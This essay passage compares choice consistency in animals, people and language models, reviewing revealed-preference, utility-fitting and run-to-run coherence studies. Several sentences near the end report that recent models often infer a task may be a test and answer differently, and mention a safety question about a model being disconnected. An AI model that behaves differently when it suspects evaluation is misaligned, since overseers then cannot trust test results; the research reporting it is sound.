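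Allen and colleagues reanalysed a 2006 experiment by Keith Chen and others in which capuchin monkeys exchanged tokens for foods such as apple slices and grapes. The monkeys' individual choices were not consistent with a single fixed utility function. Their average choices, however, gave no statistical reason to reject consistency, and neither did a test that allowed each monkey's tastes to vary from one choice to the next. Passing these two less strict tests is weak evidence of consistency, because the experiment used only two budgets, and Allen and colleagues warn that its design may make some violations hard to detect.

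### Juice, milkshakes and months of practice

Experiments with macaques usually don't use budgets. In *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles*, Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017) had monkeys choose between options that combined two drinks in varying amounts. A monkey might choose 0.6 ml of blackcurrant juice alone as often as 0.3 ml of it with 0.2 ml of grape juice (invented amounts). The monkey is then indifferent between the two options, and several equally preferred options form a curve that shows how much of one drink it will give up for the other. The monkeys' preferences were transitive and satisfied the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, which forbids direct contradictions between two choices.

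Pastor-Bernier, Volkmann and colleagues (2020), in *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, then tested 24 people in a similar way, using a fatty milkshake and a sugary one. The participants' points of indifference were slightly more precise than those of two monkeys. But each person made 504 choices in about an hour, while the monkeys had practised for months and drank fruit juice or water. These results show that practised monkeys and unpractised people can both trade one drink off against another in an orderly way, but they don't show how consistent an unpractised monkey would be.

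Researchers may also exclude some inconsistency before they start recording. Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021), in *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, found that four macaques satisfied the continuity axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. A monkey would have violated it by always choosing the option with the largest possible drink, however unlikely. But the researchers trained the monkeys for several months and began recording only once their preferences seemed stable. This makes sense for studying how a trained brain represents value, but a comparison of species based on these results could overstate the monkeys' consistency, because it would leave out any inconsistent choices they made during training.

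### Monkeys and people facing similar gambles

The independence axiom is harder to satisfy. Suppose a monkey chooses between two options (the amounts are real, but the probabilities are invented):

- A: 0.25 ml of juice for certain.
- B: a 60% chance of 0.25 ml, a 30% chance of 0.5 ml and a 10% chance of nothing.

Both options include at least a 60% chance of 0.25 ml. If the experimenter replaces that part of each option with nothing, the monkey has a new choice:

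- C: a 40% chance of 0.25 ml, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 30% chance of 0.5 ml, otherwise nothing.

The change is the same for both options, so under the axiom a monkey that prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. Many people break the axiom by taking the certain option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. The economist Maurice Allais described this pattern in the 1950s.

Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, gave three macaques 36 tests of the axiom each. Preferences clearly reversed in only 9 of the 108 tests (8%), and 8 of the 9 reversals came from one monkey. Smaller changes were much more common. In 50 tests (46%), how often the monkey chose the safer option changed significantly, for instance from 80% of the time to 60%. Not all of these changes were violations, because half of the tests scaled down the chances of winning. This brings the two options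 closer in value, so a monkey whose choices are partly random will choose less decisively even if it satisfies the axiom.

These monkeys had made more than 10,000 practice choices before the experiment, which may partly explain why so few preferences reversed.

*Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* (Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) compared the two species directly. Two macaques chose between gambles for 0, 0.25 or 0.5 ml of water, and 126 people chose between similar gambles for $0, $10 or $20. A statistical model fitted to the people's choices predicted the monkeys' choices well, with correlations of 0.81 for one monkey and 0.83 for the other. Predictions of the people's choices from the monkeys' choices were nearly as good, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.69.

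The two species were less alike in how they violated the independence axiom. Both monkeys violated it significantly, while the people's averaged choices showed no significant violation, although some individuals did violate it. A model of where people's violations occurred barely predicted where the monkeys' would (a correlation of 0.08). Two species can therefore have similar preferences overall and still be inconsistent in different choices. Much of the overall similarity is also unsurprising, because any subject that prefers a better chance of a large reward would show it.

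Seak and colleagues describe the design as exactly the same for both species, but people saw each question once, as a pie chart with numbers, and received money for one of their answers. The two monkeys saw bars on a screen, made more than 42,000 choices in total, and were rewarded after each one. Both monkeys had also taken part in the 2022 study, so the two papers are not independent evidence about macaques.

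### Children, students and Dutch adults

*GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) tested seven-year-olds, eleven-year-olds and university students. They chose bundles of crisps and juice from eleven budgets, the same set on which a random chooser avoids contradictions only 6% of the time. About a quarter of the seven-year-olds made no contradictory choices, compared with more than 60% of the eleven-year-olds and the students. The average CCEI was above 0.9 in all three groups.

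In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested 1,182 Dutch adults on 25 budgets. Participants divided money between two accounts, knowing that only one, picked at random, would pay out. Their average consistency score (CCEI) was 0.88. People with more education or income tended to be more consistent, and people who scored one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth, after allowing for income, education and family structure. This suggests that the score reflects something that matters outside the laboratory, although wealth might also give people more practice at financial decisions.

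These scores are not good evidence that Dutch adults are less consistent than seven-year-olds, because the adults faced more than twice as many budgets. Adding choices can lower the CCEI or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it, since a new choice can create a worse contradiction but can't remove an old one. The adults also chose between uncertain sums of money, which is harder than choosing snacks. Comparisons within one experiment are much safer. The seven-year-olds and the students faced identical budgets, so the difference between their scores is more informative than the difference between 0.88 and 0.9.

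### Consistent without a brain

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell without neurons. It feeds by spreading over its food, and it avoids light. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2011) offered it foods that varied in quality and in how brightly they were lit. Its choices between pairs were transitive, so the options could be ranked from best to worst. But when the researchers added a third, inferior option, the ranking of the other two changed.

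That violates a principle called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. A diner who prefers soup to salad shouldn't switch to salad because the waiter mentions a worse salad. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom is a different condition.) The slime mould seems to judge each food by comparison with whatever else is there, as people often do in shops. Katzen and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with smells, in which worms mostly satisfied both transitivity and this principle, but with many exceptions. Whether a species looks consistent can therefore depend on which principle the experimenter tests.

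Pairwise tests can be very hard to pass by luck. In one experiment, male fruit flies chose between females from ten inbred strains, two strains at a time, and their preferences formed a single ranking. If a coin toss decided each of the 45 pairs, the chance of a complete ranking would be 10!/2⁴⁵, or about one in ten million. The flies' result is therefore far harder to get by luck than the worms'. But transitivity between pairs is only part of what GARP requires. Choices between single items don't involve amounts or prices, so the flies' ranking doesn't show how they would trade one thing off against another.

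### Are simpler minds more consistent?

In *Why humans are (sometimes) less rational than other animals* (2013), Stanovich argues that simple creatures satisfy the axioms more easily, partly because people take more of the context into account. Someone may take an apple from a bowl of several but leave the last one for others. If we describe the options only as "an apple" and "nothing", the person's preference has reversed. A pigeon will take a seed whether or not it is the last one, so its choices show no such reversal.

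People also care about what their choices symbolise. A voter may queue for an hour to cast a vote that almost certainly won't change the result, because voting expresses something about who they are. People also have preferences about their own preferences, which can create conflicts that worms, as far as anyone knows, don't have. A smoker may want a cigarette while wishing they didn't want one, and may act on one desire in the morning and the other in the evening.

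If Stanovich is right, this would help explain why Sohl-Dickstein's raters judged cleverer creatures less coherent. But the first two examples show at most that people's choices are harder to describe. The person who leaves the last apple has a consistent preference if "taking the last apple" counts as a separate outcome. The smoker is a better example, since describing the cigarettes more carefully doesn't remove the conflict.

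The experimental record doesn't clearly support the argument either. Slime moulds and worms break some of the principles, and capuchins fail the strict test. Seven-year-olds contradict themselves more than students do, which they shouldn't if simplicity were enough for consistency. Katzen and colleagues also cite studies that link GARP violations in people to frontal lobe damage and, among older people, to loss of tissue there. But a damaged brain isn't a simpler brain in Stanovich's sense. And a test with crisps and juice removes most of the context and symbolism that he thinks cause inconsistency, so he could accept that older children do better on it.

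A fair test of his argument would offer the same creatures the same goods, with more context in some trials and less in others. For example, people could choose snacks alone or in front of friends who also want some. If people contradicted themselves more often in company, and chimpanzees did so less than people but more than worms, the argument would look much stronger. Comparing a person's choices between jobs with a worm's choices between two kinds of bacteria would not settle the question.

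### When inconsistency is useful

Some choices that look inconsistent help an animal. Suppose a bird gets four berries a minute at one bush and one a minute at another. If it always fed at the first bush, its choices would be perfectly consistent, but it would never find out if the second had ripened. By visiting the second bush occasionally, the bird misses a few berries but may gain many times more later.

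In a 1978 experiment by the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik with John Krebs and Peter Taylor, great tits could feed at two places that supplied food at different rates. The birds tried both before settling on the better one, roughly as a model of optimal sampling predicted. An observer who recorded only the early choices would have seen a bird repeatedly choosing the worse place.

Choices also depend on the state of an animal's body. The fruit shopper's two purchases would make sense if the shopper had eaten too many oranges on the first day. In 2004 Kacelnik, Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Lorena Pompilio showed that a similar explanation can account for apparently irrational choices by starlings. Adding a poor third option changed the birds' preference between the other two, much as it had for the slime mould. But birds have to learn about each option by using it, and a bird learning about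 a poor one may end up hungrier. The effect appeared only when the birds' bodily state differed between the two situations.

An observer could misuse this kind of explanation by attributing any contradiction to an unseen change in hunger or curiosity. The starling experiment avoids that problem because the researchers controlled the birds' state separately from the choice. For a similar reason, researchers limited how much people drank in the milkshake experiment and checked whether their preferences drifted during the session.

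### The same axiom under different conditions

The experiments differ in almost everything except the mathematics:

| Choosers | Goods | What each individual faced | What had to be consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 worms | Two kinds of bacteria | One of seven budgets, for 12 minutes | Group averages |
| Capuchins | Foods such as apple slices and grapes | Two budgets, many times | Single choices (failed) and averages (not rejected) |
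| Macaques | Small drinks, some of them uncertain | Thousands of choices after months of practice, without budgets | How often they chose each option |
| Children and students | Crisps and juice | Eleven budgets, once each | Single choices |
| Dutch adults | Money, with an even chance of each payment | 25 budgets, once each | Single choices |

The difference in the last column alone can reverse a conclusion about consistency. A macaque that picks option A in 60% of trials and option B in 40% counts as preferring A, and it can satisfy every axiom while varying its choice from trial to trial. A person who varied in the same way in a GARP experiment would produce contradictions and get a lower CCEI, and so could look less consistent than the macaque even if the two were equally consistent.

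Choosers can therefore be compared on whether they violate the same condition when they face similar budgets, make a similar number of choices and have had similar practice. The comparisons of trained with untrained worms and of children with students meet that standard. The comparison of monkeys with people comes closest to it in the gambling experiment, but the goods and the amount of practice still differed.

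Experimenters could remove some of the remaining differences. People could choose from each budget many times, which would let researchers test their averages as well as their single choices. Researchers could also report how a random chooser would score under the same conditions, including any averaging. The worm is the hardest case because it would have to work through many budgets without filling up, and after two hours of eating it is no longer in the state in which it started.

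## Choice experiments with AI models

A language model doesn't get full as a worm does, so an experimenter can offer it any number of budgets. It is difficult, though, to interpret the model's choices and identify what is making them.

### Budgets for language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 budgets in four areas: risk, payments at different times, sharing with another person, and food. *Revealed Rationality*, by the economist Andrews (2026), reports that the model's average CCEI, which measures how closely choices satisfy GARP, was above 0.997 in every area. People in a parallel experiment scored lower. The model's scores hardly changed when the experimenters made its output more random or told it to answer as a person of a certain age or gender, but did change with the wording of the task.

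In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Yao and colleagues repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four newer models. In the risk task, which is like the one Dutch adults faced, the model divides 100 points between two accounts that convert points into money at different rates. In the sharing task, the model divides the points between itself and a stranger. Each model went through 25 budgets in one conversation, with its earlier answers still visible, and the researchers ran 100 such conversations per task.

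| Chooser | Average CCEI, risk | Average CCEI, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People, across several comparable experiments | 0.881 to 0.980 | 0.860 to 0.967 |

Qwen and Llama, the two small models, scored lower when all 25 budgets came in a single message, and also when they had to pick from 21 listed allocations instead of naming their own. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were equally consistent whether the budgets came in one message or 25.

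### What a perfect score requires

A one-line program that always puts half its points in each account would score 1.000 in both tasks, because a chooser that spends fixed shares of its budget never violates GARP. A program that puts everything in the account with the better rate would also score 1.000. A perfect score therefore shows that a model applied some consistent rule, which may be very simple.

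Andrews points out that these experiments used only two goods and fairly few budgets, and suggests richer tests, since models can answer far more questions than people. More goods would make it harder to pass by luck, though the program that divides its points equally would still pass.

The CCEI can also miss a contradiction when a basket the shopper turned down costs exactly the whole budget. Suppose the fruit shopper spends $8 on 2 apples and 3 oranges when apples cost $1 and oranges $2. They could have bought 4 apples and 2 oranges for the same money. The next day, with $10 and the prices swapped, they buy 4 apples and 2 oranges, although 2 apples and 3 oranges would have cost only $7. These choices violate GARP. But if the first budget shrinks by even a cent, the shopper can no longer afford the basket they turned down and the contradiction disappears, so the CCEI is 1. Andrews proves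 that such ties almost never happen if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range.

His main proposal is to use such tests in training as well as evaluation. A developer could generate budgets automatically, calculate 1 − CCEI, and train the model to reduce it, without anyone having to say which choices are right. He stresses that a model could pass every test and still have terrible goals. If developers adopted his proposal, a high CCEI would become weaker evidence about a model's other choices, because they would have trained the model on this kind of test.

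### Reading preferences from probabilities

Economists usually have to infer how strongly someone prefers one option from how often they choose it. With some language models they can look directly. The probability that a model gives to each possible next word comes from a score called a *logit*. If the model has to answer "A" or "B", and the software uses its standard setting for randomness, then

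P(A) ÷ P(B) = exp(logit of A − logit of B).

A gap of 1 between the logits means that the model answers "A" about 73% of the time.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used this on seven models whose internal numbers are public. For five others, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they mostly had to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers. Each question offered portfolios described by an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures risk. They then fitted the utility function

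V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a larger β means a greater dislike of risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, but β ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Two models at opposite ends of the range would value a pair of portfolios like this:

| Model | 6% return, standard deviation 10% | 12% return, standard deviation 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B (β = 0.003) | 5.59 | 8.87 |
| Ministral 3 8B (β = 0.011) | 4.50 | 0.52 |

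Qwen tends to choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one. Buchanan and Foster also estimated how much a difference in utility changes the logits. Their estimates imply that Ministral would choose the safer portfolio in only about 60% of answers.

When both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one label. GPT-4o's score implies that it gave the same letter more than 99% of the time. To remove this bias, Buchanan and Foster asked each question twice, with the portfolios swapped, and took half the difference between the results. For example, if a model's preference for X over Y is worth 1 logit and being listed first is worth 3, the first option leads by 4 logits when X is first and by 2 when Y is first. Half the difference is 1 logit, the model's preference for X.

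After this correction, the models did well on most axioms. They always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Their preferences were transitive in 86% to 100% of the chains of three portfolios, depending on the model, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But the model in the example would usually choose whichever portfolio came first, so its actual answers would contradict each other despite its clear corrected preference. As with the worms, the consistency is a property of an average, in this case over two ways of asking, and a user who asks only once gets an uncorrected answer.

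The models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the slime mould violated. When the researchers added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than both others, the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other changed in every model. GPT-4o scored 0.30, which means the odds changed by a factor of nearly six, for instance from 2:1 to more than 11:1. The extra portfolio mostly changed how strong a preference was rather than its direction, so it would change the choice only when two options were close.

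### A utility function for 500 outcomes

Portfolios have only two features, so a model could rank them consistently by calculation. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 outcomes with no common measure, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

Each question described two outcomes and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and several times over, which gave the share of answers in favour of each outcome. They then fitted a *random-utility model*, in which an outcome's utility varies around an average μ with variance σ². The predicted probability that a model chooses x over y is

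P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are 1.2 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the result is Φ(0.8), or 79%.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the numbers fitted to a model's answers could also predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. The researchers also checked triples of outcomes for cyclic preferences. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%.

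"Utility Engineering" (Mazeika et al., 2025) concluded that value systems emerge in language models as the models get larger. It also used utilities fitted to the models' choices to calculate exchange rates between outcomes, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

The low rate of cycles is strong evidence that the models' average choices are consistent, especially because the answers came from separate conversations in which the model couldn't see its earlier answers. But a model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time when each pair is presented in both orders, so the method treats it as indifferent. Every question also required a choice, so a model had no way to say that two outcomes were equally good or that it couldn't compare them.

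### When a model may answer "no preference"

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) used two scales to ask GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that answer for every pair of countries.

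Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the hierarchy came from how the questions were asked. GPT-4o may instead have learned that valuing everyone equally is the acceptable thing to say. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model might deny such a preference if asked outright.

Exchange rates could help decide between these explanations. A model that used nationality only to break ties would always save the larger number of people, so it would never give up ten Americans for one Japanese person. Khan and colleagues averaged the model's ratings of countries and did not estimate exchange rates, so their result doesn't explain the ten-to-one figure. A better test would keep the "no preference" option and offer ten lives in one country against eleven in another. An indifferent model should choose the eleven, while one that couldn't compare the countries might still choose "no preference".

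Khan and colleagues also gave five models an opinion survey and changed only its layout, for example by reversing the order of answers that ran from "very important" to "not at all important". The models' answers often shifted by more than people's answers to the same questions typically differ between countries. This is a serious problem for surveys that use a single format, but less so for Mazeika and colleagues, who averaged over the order of the options and found similar utilities after changing the wording or translating the questions.

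### The same question inside a different task

People usually ask a model for something as part of a task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and without any task. Each model compared every pair of 50 outcomes 20 times in each of the five settings, making 122,500 choices in total.

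The overall order of outcomes was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two settings. Saving a life ranked above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it, whatever the model was writing. However, 61% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two settings. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

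Exchange rates also varied across the five settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of that spread is noise, because five estimates would differ even if the underlying rate were constant. Rates in any two settings typically differed by a factor of 1.55. A statement such as "this model values one life in Japan as much as ten in the United States" therefore needs to specify the task.

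When Llama 3.3 70B compared countries on qualities such as culture and democracy, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of tests, while rephrasing the question did so in 10%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was the most sensitive to the task, and the smallest model was the least sensitive. Five models provide only weak evidence, but the pattern suggests that as a model improves, it can become more consistent within each setting while differing more between settings.

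A person might also give different answers in an essay for a teacher and a post for strangers without having changed their mind. Trhlik and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user wanted.

### Seven versions of one outcome

*Incoherent Values?* tested whether models' preferences extend to new cases. The researchers took 100 outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* experiment and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. In an invented example, the versions might range from a law that bans all criticism of the government to one that protects all of it. A model then compared each version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. If the model values free speech, it should choose each version of the law at least as often as the next worse one.

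Each test compared seven versions of a law with one unrelated outcome. A model passed if it never chose a better version over that outcome less often than a worse one. The average pass rate was 60%, and the highest was 80%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. Nearly all the models ordered the versions correctly more than 94% of the time when comparing them directly, but they didn't always apply that judgement when comparing a version with an unrelated outcome.

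Larger models were not reliably more consistent. The table shows pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

This does not necessarily contradict the finding that consistency improves with scale. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, so size is no longer a simple measure of what a model has learned. The researchers suspect that this imitation may make the smaller models more consistent.

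The pass rate is also hard to interpret. A single changed answer out of 20 can turn a pass into a failure, yet a model that never chose the law, however good the version, would pass with seven rates of zero. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate and notably flat curves, so some of its passes may show only that the quality of the law made no difference. Reasoning raised the pass rates of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but made a statistically reliable upward trend less common, so part of that gain may also come from choices that did not depend on the law's quality.

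### Preferences that do not affect effort

A model that really wanted one outcome more than another might work harder to bring about the one it preferred. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, began by repeating the utility fitting on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and GLM-5.1. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the basic result of *Utility Engineering* holds for models from 2026.

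The same models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the entries without knowing which version each came from.

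The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because when the prompt simply urged them to try hard, their entries beat ordinary ones 77% of the time. Entries written for a sponsor with a harmful cause, of the kind developers train models to avoid, won only 40% of the time against entries with no cause attached.

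A professional translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both, so the result doesn't prove that the models have no preferences. The models may also not have treated the sponsor as real. But the experiment undermines the inference that a model is trying to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest because a utility function fits its choices well. Its rankings show choice consistency, but single-goal fit would require them to predict what it does in other tasks.

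### A model and a hungry worm

GPT-4o scored 1.000 on the risk task, and Katzen and colleagues' worms violated no axiom on average, but these results support different conclusions. The worms ate the bacteria they chose, and the same behaviour feeds them outside the laboratory. GPT-4o's points were never exchanged for anything, and the model would have been in the same state afterwards whatever it chose.

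Language models have also been trained on a great deal of economics writing, including descriptions of tests like these, so a model may recognise the task and work out a consistent answer, as an economics student could. Its choices would still be consistent, but the score would be a poorer guide to situations the model doesn't recognise. GPT-3.5's sensitivity to wording suggests that recognition matters. An experimenter could check by presenting the same budgets in an unfamiliar story, such as dividing a crew's hours between two repairs, and seeing whether the CCEI falls. Recent models also often infer that a task may be a test, and may answer differently when they do.

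Unlike a model, the worm can't have read about GARP or be trying to look rational, so its choices are good evidence about how it feeds. They are not evidence about how it would make choices unlike those its ancestors faced, whereas a model can rank outcomes as different as a pet parrot and a nuclear war. Comparing their scores directly would therefore mix a narrow set of choices that affect the worm with a very wide set that don't affect the model.

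### Which thing is choosing

A worm's choices belong to the worm. With a language model, the chooser could be the *weights*, which are the numbers fixed by training and shared by every copy. It could instead be a single conversation, the persona the model adopts, or the model together with its tools and memory. Researchers settle the matter, often without discussing it, when they decide which answers have to agree:

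| Study | Answers that have to agree | Implied chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 25 budgets in one conversation | One conversation |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Answers from many separate conversations | The weights |
| Trhlik and colleagues | Answers given during the same kind of task, then across tasks | The weights during one task, then the weights alone |

The result can depend on whether the weights or each persona counts as the chooser. Suppose a model buys 2 apples and 3 oranges on the fruit shop's first day when told to act as a nutritionist, and 3 apples and 2 oranges on the second when told to act as a chef. These are the original shopper's contradictory purchases, with a CCEI of 0.875, if the weights are the chooser, but there is no contradiction if each persona is a separate chooser. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each set of questions, because it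 isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree.

The evidence on roles is mixed. Wang and colleagues told their models to answer as people of various ages, ethnicities and occupations, and no role significantly changed any model's CCEI. In a separate set of games, the roles did change what the models chose. This pattern fits personas that each have their own tastes and pursue them consistently, but it also fits a single system that can act out whatever tastes a prompt suggests. However, Wen (2025), as summarised by Andrews, found that expert roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. If so, changing the persona can affect how consistently a model chooses as well as what it chooses.

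Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much underlies a persona. *Incoherent Values?* describes the view of Murray Shanahan and colleagues that a model is a superposition of many possible characters with no single stable identity. It also cites experiments in which personas correspond to stable patterns inside the model, which makes them more than a surface style. Dennett's test offers a practical way to choose between the candidates by asking whose goals best predict the behaviour. The best candidate may depend on which choice is being predicted. An observer can predict from the weights that a model will rank saving a life above receiving money in any setting, but also needs to know what the model is writing to predict how it ranks one death against AI self-modification.

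Retraining a model can also change its preferences. Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen attitudes to risk, one nearly neutral and one more cautious, and its later choices closely matched each target. An investor who uses such a model may be relying on the developer's attitude to risk, or on one that another company later trained into it.

When an AI model has memory, whether its choices look consistent can depend on what an observer counts as the chooser. Suppose a shopping assistant saves the note "the customer dislikes risk" and then refuses a gamble it would have accepted the day before. An observer who treats the model's weights as the chooser sees a reversal, because the weights haven't changed. One who counts the note as part of the chooser sees an agent that has learned something, and one who attributes the choice to the customer may see no change of preference.

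## Whether AI models pursue one goal across repeated runs and long tasks

In most choice experiments, a model only has to name the option it prefers. An agent repairing software may take a hundred actions, and it could prefer the right result throughout but still take actions that don't lead to it. Some researchers test for this by repeating a task many times and comparing the results. Others check whether a model keeps to its goal during one long task.

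### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues ran each model at least 30 times on almost every task, without retraining it in between, and split its error into two parts. *Bias* is the error of the model's average answer, and *variance* is how far the individual answers scatter around that average. (Statisticians write the first part as bias squared, but I call it bias for short.) Then

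error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias + variance).

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. Each answer is represented by four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of an answer is the sum of its squared differences from the correct one, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

A model that picks B every time has an average answer of (0, 1, 0, 0). Its bias is 2 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0.

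Another model picks A in half of its runs, B in a quarter and C in a quarter. Its average answer is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0), so

bias = (1 − 0.5)² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375.

Each A answer lies at a squared distance of 0.375 from the average, and each B or C answer at 0.875, so

variance = 0.5 × 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.625.

The total error is 1, as it should be for a model that makes an error of 2 half the time, and the error-incoherence is 0.625.

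Hägele and colleagues add up the variances for a set of questions and divide by the total error. Their main results for multiple-choice questions use logarithms instead of squares, but the version with squares showed the same patterns. On these questions, the leading models had to give a probability for each option rather than a single letter.

### Four kinds of task

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks differed in what counted as success and in what changed from one run to the next:

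| Task | Target | What changed between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Science and general knowledge questions | The correct option | Random choice of words, and the sample questions shown beforehand |
| Repairing faults in real software | Passing every test of the code | Random choice of words |
| Questions about AI safety | The answer labelled as safe | Random choice of words |
| Imitating an optimiser | The lowest point of a function | The starting point |

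Only the middle two rows strictly measure run-to-run consistency. In the first row, each model received ten different sets of sample questions and answered three times after each set, so the variance also includes the effect of changing the sample questions.

Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers from run to run on a safety question about being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues chose this question as an illustration because its answers were among the most variable. They also asked the safety questions without answer options. With no correct answer to compare against, they could measure only how much the replies differed in meaning.

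An *optimiser* (last row) is a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The researchers trained small models to predict an optimiser's next step, then let each model take 2,048 steps on its own from thousands of starting points. The models always gave their most probable output, so their steps involved no randomness. The experiment tested whether a model ends up in the same place wherever it starts, which is closer to what people usually mean by pursuing a goal.

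### Longer reasoning and larger models

In all four kinds of task, error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Models reason for longer on hard questions, so the rise could simply mean that they guess when a question is too hard. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the model's median reasoning length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

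That comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but the question itself could still explain the result. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to any of them. Answers from longer runs would then vary more, whichever model was answering. Alternatively, a model that starts badly may both reason for longer and reach an unusual answer.

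By contrast, giving models a larger allowance for reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This counts against the idea that long reasoning by itself makes models less coherent, though a larger allowance may also help them notice and correct mistakes.

The effect of model size depended on the task. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less scattered than smaller models' on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, they were equally or slightly more scattered, but the trend was noisy. In the optimiser experiment, bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew. On average, the larger models ended very close to the lowest point, but individual attempts still missed it in different directions.

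Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. If the model in the example answered five times and we averaged the results, its variance would fall from 0.625 to 0.125 and its error-incoherence to 0.25. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average five emails it has sent to a customer.

### How a better model can get a worse score

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence does not measure how often a model makes mistakes. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever fails, yet its error-incoherence is almost 1, while a broken model that always gives the same output scores 0.

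The problem is easiest to see when all the model's wrong answers are the same. If the model is right in a share p of its runs, its bias is 2(1 − p)² and its variance is 2p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the sum of the two gives an error-incoherence of p. For comparison, the last column of this table gives the consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use for AI agents, (2p − 1)².

| Share of runs that are right | Bias | Variance | Error-incoherence | Consistency score |
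|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.64 |

A model whose accuracy improves from 60% to 90% gives the same answer more often, so it is more consistent by any ordinary standard, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9. This may help explain why Graham and colleagues, who re-analysed the raw data from the *Hot Mess* experiments, found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend to error-incoherence.

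A model's score can fall rather than rise as the model improves, because the researchers add up errors over many questions. This happens if the model learns to answer most of them correctly every time but stays wrong in the same way on the few that remain. Something like this may have happened on the easy questions.

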